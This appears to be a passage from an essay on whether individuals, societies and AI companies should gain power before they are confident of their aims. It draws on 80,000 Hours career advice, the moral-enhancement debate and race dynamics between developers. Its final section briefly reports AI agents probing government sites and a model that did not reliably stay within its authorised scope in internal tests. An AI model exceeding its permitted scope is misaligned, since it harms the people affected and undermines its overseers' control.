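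Waiting also has downsides. 80,000 Hours' *Career capital* reports US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures showing that people's earnings grew by about 6.5% a year between the ages of 18 and 24, 3.3% between 25 and 34, 1.9% between 35 and 44, and 0.1% between 45 and 54. Someone whose earnings grew at these rates would earn about 2.6 times as much at 54 as at 18.

The cost to her of a year of doing nothing depends on why earnings grow. If they grow because people get older, she loses only a year of beginner's pay. If they grow because people gain experience, she reaches every later stage a year late, and by retirement she has missed a year at her highest pay. The true cost is probably somewhere in between. In the same figures, earnings between ages 18 and 24 grew by 9.2% a year for people with a bachelor's degree and by 2.4% for people who hadn't finished high school. We would expect this if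 early skills make later ones easier to learn, but graduates also differ from other people in family background and school performance, which might explain some of the gap.

Changing direction halfway can be expensive too. 80,000 Hours cites the economist Bryan Caplan's finding that the last year of an American degree raises earnings by about 30%, while each of the first three years adds only about 6%. If that is right, a student who has serious doubts in her first term should deal with them quickly, because she would lose little by leaving then. If her doubts first arise near the end of her third year, she may do better to finish, even if she never uses the subject. She should still decide separately whether to pursue the career she had planned, such as medicine.

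We can combine the cost of training with the chance of having the wrong goal. According to 80,000 Hours, someone with only five years in which to be useful can still gain by spending one of them on becoming 30% more productive. Four years at 1.3 make 5.2, which is slightly more than 5. Now suppose the training helps only if she stays with her present goal, which she does with chance *p*. With *T* years left and a gain of *g*, a year of training is worthwhile if

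*p* > 1/(*g*(*T* − 1)).

| Years left, including the year of training | Gain needed if she is certain to keep the goal | Chance of keeping it needed for a 30% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 83% |
| 10 | 11% | 37% |
| 40 | 2.6% | 9% |

So the confidence a person needs seems to depend a great deal on age, even though the rule doesn't include it. A young person can reasonably train for something she will probably give up, provided that pursuing it by mistake does no harm, while someone near the end of a career needs to be fairly sure of the goal first.

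### A change of mind about flexible skills

80,000 Hours gives advice based on such considerations, and its advice has changed. Its earlier guide recommended gaining plenty of "career capital" early on, meaning whatever puts a person in a better position to do good later, such as skills, connections, credentials, character and savings. According to *Career capital*, an entry in an online reference work about effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible), 80,000 Hours used to advise people who were unsure of their path to build flexible career capital, which is useful in many jobs. Flexible career capital is nearly the same as general ability.

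80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* reports that some readers took the guide to mean that they should start in consulting, software engineering or technology companies. By December 2017 the organisation thought these were rarely the best first jobs for people who wanted to work on the problems it considered most important, and it decided that it had put too much emphasis on flexibility. It thought most of these readers should enter one of its recommended careers directly or perhaps go to graduate school, since people can gain useful skills while doing useful work. It still thought that flexible skills might be best for someone who was very uncertain what to aim for.

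A year after the staff noticed the problem, the old article was still on the website. They had drafted two replacements but published neither, and they admitted that they should have added a warning a year earlier. *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020) still listed the balance between transferable and specialist skills among the things the organisation might have wrong. Todd, who ran the organisation, also worried about people who squeeze themselves into a recommended field, such as someone who might become a slightly above-average economist when she could have been an outstanding psychologist.

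By 2023 the advice was blunter. *How to make your career plan*, from that year's guide, told readers to explore, then build career capital, then use it, rather than try to keep their options open. It recommended having a plan A, a plan B, and a plan Z in case neither worked out, and updating the plan every couple of years. The guide rejects having no plan, but a person with three plans and regular reviews has still kept several options open, so the advice is less opposed to Rawls than it sounds.

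80,000 Hours announced a new edition of the guide for May 2026. It currently warns against both failing to invest in oneself and waiting too long to be useful. It compares spending two years at a nonprofit with spending two years at Deloitte, a large professional services firm, and then moving to a nonprofit. It says starting at Deloitte makes sense only if it leads to a significantly more senior post. It advises people who aren't sure where they want to end up to ask where they would learn fastest, which might be an ordinary organisation with an excellent mentor. For people who think artificial intelligence will change everything within about five years, the guide says a delay has to bring a much larger gain to be worthwhile.

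The guide also suggests how long to search. If you have ten years and an even chance of finding a career four times as good as your present one, it says that searching is worthwhile for up to five years. An even chance of 4 is worth 2 on average, and five years at 2 equal ten years at 1. But this assumes that the years after a failed search are worth nothing. If you can return to your present career, the remaining years are worth 2.5 on average, and the limit is six years. Both figures are upper limits, so someone who could find out in six months shouldn't spend five years searching.

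It is hard to know whether the new advice works better than the old, because 80,000 Hours hasn't compared similar people who followed different advice. It made the change mainly because of what its staff thought about the world's problems and how they saw readers respond. An outside analyst questioned some of the people whose careers 80,000 Hours claimed to have changed, and estimated that its 2018 evaluation had overstated its effect by a factor of two. 80,000 Hours deserves credit for publishing that estimate, but its advice on flexibility is still mostly informed opinion.

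These comparisons also assume that the only danger of building career capital is spending too long on it. 80,000 Hours has described a case in which someone gained it in a harmful way. Before 2019, one of its advisers was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The person they advised published research to advance their career, and later regretted it because they thought it might help someone develop dangerous technology.

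## Should societies and companies wait for sound aims before gaining power?

A scientist who publishes a dangerous finding makes many people more capable at once, including some with terrible aims. So even if it is reasonable for a student to build her abilities while she is unsure which goals to pursue, it might be unwise for a whole society to do the same.

The English statesman and philosopher Francis Bacon would let humanity gain power over nature and trust right reason and true religion to govern its use. In *Novum Organum* (1620, edited by Joseph Devey in 1902), he considers the objection that people will use the arts and sciences for wicked or luxurious purposes. He replies that one could say the same of talent, courage, strength, beauty, wealth and even light.

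Bertrand Russell was much less hopeful. In a passage from *The Impact of Science on Society* (1952), reproduced on the website *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, he describes a race between people's skill at achieving their ends and their folly in choosing them. If the ends are foolish enough, he writes, "every increase in the skill required to achieve them is to the bad". He thought humanity had survived so far because it was ignorant and incompetent.

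Russell's claim is conditional, so Bacon could accept it and still deny that people are foolish enough for the condition to hold. Russell doesn't recommend stopping science. He wants wisdom, which in *The Scientific Outlook* means a right conception of the ends of life, to grow as much as knowledge does. A society could meet that demand by becoming wiser while it goes on learning.

It would be hard for a society to learn first and become powerful later because, as Bacon writes in his *First Book of Aphorisms*, human knowledge and human power coincide. He reasons that people can't produce an effect without knowing its cause. Someone who finds out how a disease spreads has also learned something about how to spread it.

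A society also has no single set of goals. Russell (1924), in *Icarus or The Future of Science*, feared that science would increase the power of dominant groups rather than make people happy. Even if those groups mean well, a few other people may not.

### A few people with terrible aims

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that those few people are a reason to be wary of cognitive enhancement, by which they meant using drugs, implants or genetic changes to make people better at thinking. They wanted moral enhancement to go with it, meaning similar treatments that would make people more altruistic and just. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their five main claims, which are roughly these:

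1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, smaller and smaller groups can harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed this up.
3. In a population as large as ours, some people are bound to want to do it, unless moral enhancement reaches nearly everyone.
4. Nobody can enhance people morally on that scale now, or is likely to soon.
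5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes it more so, until people find and apply effective moral enhancement.

Arithmetic shows why the second and third claims are worrying together. Suppose each person able to release a deadly virus has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. If a thousand people are able to, the chance that at least one of them does is about 0.1% a year. If a million are able to, it is about 63%. The chance rises because more people have the ability, even though nobody's character has got worse. To bring it down to 1%, each of the million would have to become a hundred times less likely to release the virus.

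So a society can have good aims and still be unsafe. When the student is confident about medicine, she knows something about the person who will use her skills, but a society that is confident about its shared goals has learned very little about its worst members. For societies, the rule would therefore have to require much more than confidence in shared goals, and perhaps more than any society could achieve.

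### Is it easier to harm than to help?

Harris calls the first claim "totally implausible". Persson and Savulescu had cited the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, in which a gunman killed 32 people within minutes, and said it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in the same time. Harris replies that someone who notices a fire in a school and raises the alarm may save more. In December 2009, a passenger helped overpower a man who was trying to blow up a plane carrying 290 people. Voting to fund famine relief or vaccines also takes only a few minutes.

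Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, answer that such opportunities are rare. Most of their readers could drive a car into a crowd on any day, but few ever get the chance to stop a bomber. Smallpox vaccination saved hundreds of millions of lives, but it took a ten-year programme that had to reach every country. People spreading the virus through major airports could start an epidemic far more quickly, without knowing how to make a vaccine. Persson and Savulescu compare a human life to a house of cards, which needs nearly all its cards in place to stand, so removing one can bring it down.

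This seems right about opportunities. It also explains why defence is hard, since defenders may have to succeed every time. If they stop 99% of attacks, their chance of stopping a hundred in a row is only about 37%.

Persson and Savulescu's second argument is weaker. They say that killing someone does more harm than saving her life does good, because the rescue is only one of many things she needs to go on living. But they define a benefit as making someone better off than she would have been without the action. By that definition, rescuing someone who would otherwise have died today gives her all the good life she goes on to have, which is as much as killing her would take away.

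Harris also points out that people can cause disasters without being wicked. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who worried that a global village would have its global village idiots. Persson and Savulescu agree, and say they claimed only that moral enhancement was necessary for safety, not sufficient. Harris's point still weakens the case for putting morals before intelligence. If a careless technician is as likely as a murderer to release the virus, making technicians more intelligent might prevent as many deaths as making everyone kinder.

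### The science that moral enhancement needs

In *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), Elizabeth Fenton objects that moral enhancement of the kind Persson and Savulescu want requires a great deal more science, and that cognitively enhanced scientists would develop it sooner. A society that waited for better morals before becoming cleverer might therefore never get either. The strict version of the rule had the same problem, because the student needed bus fare and some ability to reason before she could examine her goals.

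Fenton's other objection is about what we lose by waiting. Persson and Savulescu compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of gaining a little, and said it would be almost crazy to enter. Fenton replies that the gain is small only for people who already live well, and that many others are living with disease, disability or failing crops.

I think the lottery is also misleading because refusing to enter it seems safe. Fenton notes that a society which holds back may still destroy itself, for instance through climate change that cleverer scientists could have stopped. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a society has a 5% chance of a catastrophe that better science could help prevent, and a 2% chance of one caused by misusing science. If faster progress halves the first risk and doubles the second, the total falls from 7% to 6.5%, but if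 it triples the second instead, the total rises to 8.5%.

Persson and Savulescu later defended giving special weight to even slight risks of a major catastrophe. That doesn't help us choose when both options risk catastrophe. *Risk, Russian-roulette and lotteries* adds that Persson and Savulescu tend to conflate risk with uncertainty. In a lottery we know the odds, but nobody knows whether faster science would double the danger of misuse or triple it.

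### Harris on reasoning and freedom

Harris thinks we already have the best methods of moral enhancement, which are upbringing, education and anything that helps people reason. A racist usually holds false beliefs about the people he dislikes, and others can correct those beliefs. Harris credits education, public disapproval and legislation with a dramatic fall in racism over a century. He doubts that a drug could do as well, because it would have to weaken bad aversions and leave good ones alone. A person would not be morally better for feeling no strong aversion to someone who had tortured her family.

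Persson and Savulescu reply that knowing what is right is often not enough. Someone may accept that racism is baseless and still flinch at a person of another race, or turn on his neighbours when food runs short. They cite Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s. Harris himself says that people are lamentably bad at doing what they know they should. Persson and Savulescu hope that biological treatment could strengthen people's motivation to act on what they know.

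But stronger motivation can be dangerous too. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) distinguishes a treatment that would ensure that people became more moral from one that would only make them more motivated to be moral. The difference matters because a drug that strengthened an inquisitor's resolve would make him worse.

Whoever designs the treatment also has to know what sound aims are. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, objects that calling a treatment "moral enhancement" assumes a disputed account of what it is to act morally. On that account, alcohol and ecstasy could count as moral enhancers too. Persson and Savulescu thought that moral enhancement should be compulsory if a safe and effective form were developed. A government that could change everyone's motives would have an enormous new power, and might use it to pursue a mistaken goal. Under the rule, it should not have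 that power until it is confident about morality. So a supporter of the rule can't simply recommend moral enhancement as the way to become ready for other kinds of power.

Harris's best-known objection is that virtue requires freedom, because there is no virtue in doing what one must. He quotes Milton's God, who made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". But someone who would never consider cheating is no less free than someone who sometimes cheats. Persson and Savulescu also answer Harris with a dilemma. If people can be free when causes fully determine what they do, a treatment that makes them choose well more often leaves them as free as before. If they are free only when nothing fully determines their choices, no treatment can be fully effective, so they keep some freedom.

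That answer works for someone who asks for help in doing what she already thinks right, but less well for someone who never agreed to the treatment. The two sides later argued about a more extreme case, an imaginary computer called the God Machine that predicts people's decisions and prevents them from committing atrocities. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, argue that the machine would leave people extensive freedom, and that preventing harm to victims justifies taking away the rest. Because it leaves people their abilities and blocks only the worst uses, the machine would address the main worry behind the rule, but only if its builders had the right idea of an atrocity and nobody else could take control of it.

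### Enhancing some people first

Harris thought Persson and Savulescu wanted science to wait, and complained that people would go on dying of preventable causes in the meantime. Persson and Savulescu denied this. They had said only that progress was worse in one respect, and had explicitly left open whether it was worse overall. They need science to produce moral enhancement, so they say it would hardly be coherent for them to put cognitive enhancement on hold, and they ask why we can't pursue both.

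But they have also suggested that technological progress has been bad on balance since roughly the middle of the twentieth century, when people gained the power to destroy all worthwhile life on earth, as long as people can't handle that power responsibly. They answer the case for slowing down by arguing that there is almost no chance of people giving up this power, so the best hope is to control how they use it.

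Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), think Harris's reading was fair and propose a two-stage solution. At first, only researchers working on moral enhancement would receive new kinds of cognitive enhancement, under regulation. If they made moral enhancement safe and effective, the public could have cognitive enhancement too, but anyone who wanted it would have to accept moral enhancement first.

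This order is sensible because the abilities that come first are the ones most likely to improve people's aims. It resembles letting the student learn whatever helps her notice her mistakes. But the first researchers would become cleverer before anyone had a way to make them better people. They could also use their new abilities on other problems or go to work for someone else, and a country without the same regulations could enhance its weapons designers.

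The plan also relies on telling the two kinds of enhancement apart. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (Carter and Gordon, 2014) argues that it is a mistake to assume they are separate aims. Someone who gets better at imagining how her actions will affect other people has improved in both ways. Researchers have many such disagreements. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviews 85 articles and sorts their arguments into six groups, one of which is about whether people could agree on what moral enhancement should involve.

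### Whom to make more powerful

We can also ask which members of a society should gain power, rather than whether the whole society should. *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power* (MichaelA and JustinShovelain, 2020) takes this approach to improving the long-term future. Roughly, an actor (such as a person, company or government) is benevolent if it cares about the right consequences, intelligent if it foresees them, and powerful if it has whatever helps it carry out its plans.

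They draw nine implications from this, but a small invented example shows the main idea. Suppose a project that goes as planned has an effect of 1 if the actor's aims are good and −5 if they are bad. A project that goes wrong has an effect of −2 either way. Power is the number of projects the actor can carry out.

| Aims | Chance a project goes as planned | Effect of 10 projects | Effect of 20 projects |
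|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | −2 | −4 |
| Good | 80% | 4 | 8 |
| Bad | 60% | −38 | −76 |
| Bad | 80% | −44 | −88 |

Extra power helps only in the second row. Even an actor with good aims must be right about its plans more than two-thirds of the time for extra power to help. Extra intelligence helps an actor with good aims and makes one with bad aims more harmful. Better aims help in every case, most of all when the actor is already powerful.

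MichaelA and JustinShovelain don't know exactly how much benevolence and intelligence an actor needs before more power is a good thing. They expect the answer to differ between kinds of power, such as wealth and political power. One reader of their post suspected that benevolence is harder to increase than intelligence or power. If so, the best change in the table may be the one people can least often make.

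The three also affect one another. Another reader suggested that economic growth had made people less violent. If so, more power can improve an actor's aims. Incentives matter too, since a scientist who wants to cure a disease but needs publications to keep her job may act as though she wanted publications.

Some abilities are also more useful for good goals than for bad ones. A better vaccine helps someone trying to stop an epidemic more than someone trying to start one. So a society that knows little about its members' aims can still choose to fund research that favors good ones. That seems more practical than finding out who is benevolent, although the choice isn't always clear. Research on how a virus evades a vaccine, for example, could help people with either aim.

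### When the careful hold back

Sima Guang's ruler could choose between a fool and a clever scoundrel because he made the appointments. No ruler appoints the world's states and companies, so if the careful ones wait to gain power, careless ones may get ahead.

Suppose two groups are trying to develop a powerful technology, and whichever develops it first decides how people use it. The result is worth 10 if the winner's aims are right and −30 if they are wrong. The careful group is 90% likely to have the right aims, so a win for it is worth 6 on average. The careless group is only 50% likely to have the right aims, so a win for it is worth −10 on average. If they race, each is equally likely to win.

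| What happens | Average result |
|---|---|
| The careful group holds back and the other wins | −10 |
| They race and neither changes | −2 |
| They race and cut corners, so their chances of having the right aims fall to 60% and 40% | −10 |
| Both wait until each is 95% likely to have the right aims | 8 |

The careful group does better to race than to hold back alone, even though the expected result of the race is bad. This is the strongest objection to asking a single company or country to follow the rule. The rule might still be the best policy if everyone followed it.

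But this advantage disappears in the third row, where racing makes both groups less careful, and it shrinks when there are more competitors. With nine careless groups and one careful one, all equally likely to win, the average is −8.4 if the careful group races and −10 if it doesn't. Racing also gives the other groups a reason to hurry.

Each group also has to judge whether it is the careful one. If both groups are in fact only 50% likely to have the right aims, nobody gains from having two of them in the race. But each may sincerely believe that the other is the dangerous one and use this argument to justify going faster. Before relying on the argument, a group should find out what well-informed outsiders think of its aims.

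A group can also offer to hold back if the others do. This is much safer than holding back alone, because the group can start again if the others cheat. But it has to be able to detect cheating, which is easier when the work requires a large factory than when it requires only a few people and a laboratory.

### AI companies in 2026

Competing artificial intelligence companies are building systems whose aims they can't yet vouch for. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

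That makes sense if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors and stays that way while racing them. But it makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is when everyone has the most reason to cut corners.

OpenAI, one of its main competitors, has held back several times. In September 2026 it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*). That month it also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

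Pausing training limits what a company can do, while shelving a release mostly limits what others can do with a model the company already has. OpenAI's condition for resuming requires confidence in safeguards rather than in aims, though it sounds much like the rule. A model that always stayed within its authorised scope would carry out a bad plan as reliably as a good one. OpenAI could therefore meet its condition without asking whether its plans for the technology are wise, and it also decides for itself when it is confident.

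In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed on its own only to letting in outside evaluators. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*.

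The companies likely started with evaluators because a company that lets them in gives up some privacy but need not fall behind, whereas one that slows down alone probably will. Evaluators could also make a later agreement to slow down easier to check. But until the companies make such an agreement, each can say that it would wait if the others did.

Governments could make the companies wait, but they would then hold a lot of power. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests both slowing down an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly makes itself more capable, and empowering responsible actors. Those aims can conflict, since a responsible company that slows down may lose the power to influence the others. The paper also suggests making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. If a government turned out to be wrong about what it was protecting, an expiry date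 would at least force people to debate it again.
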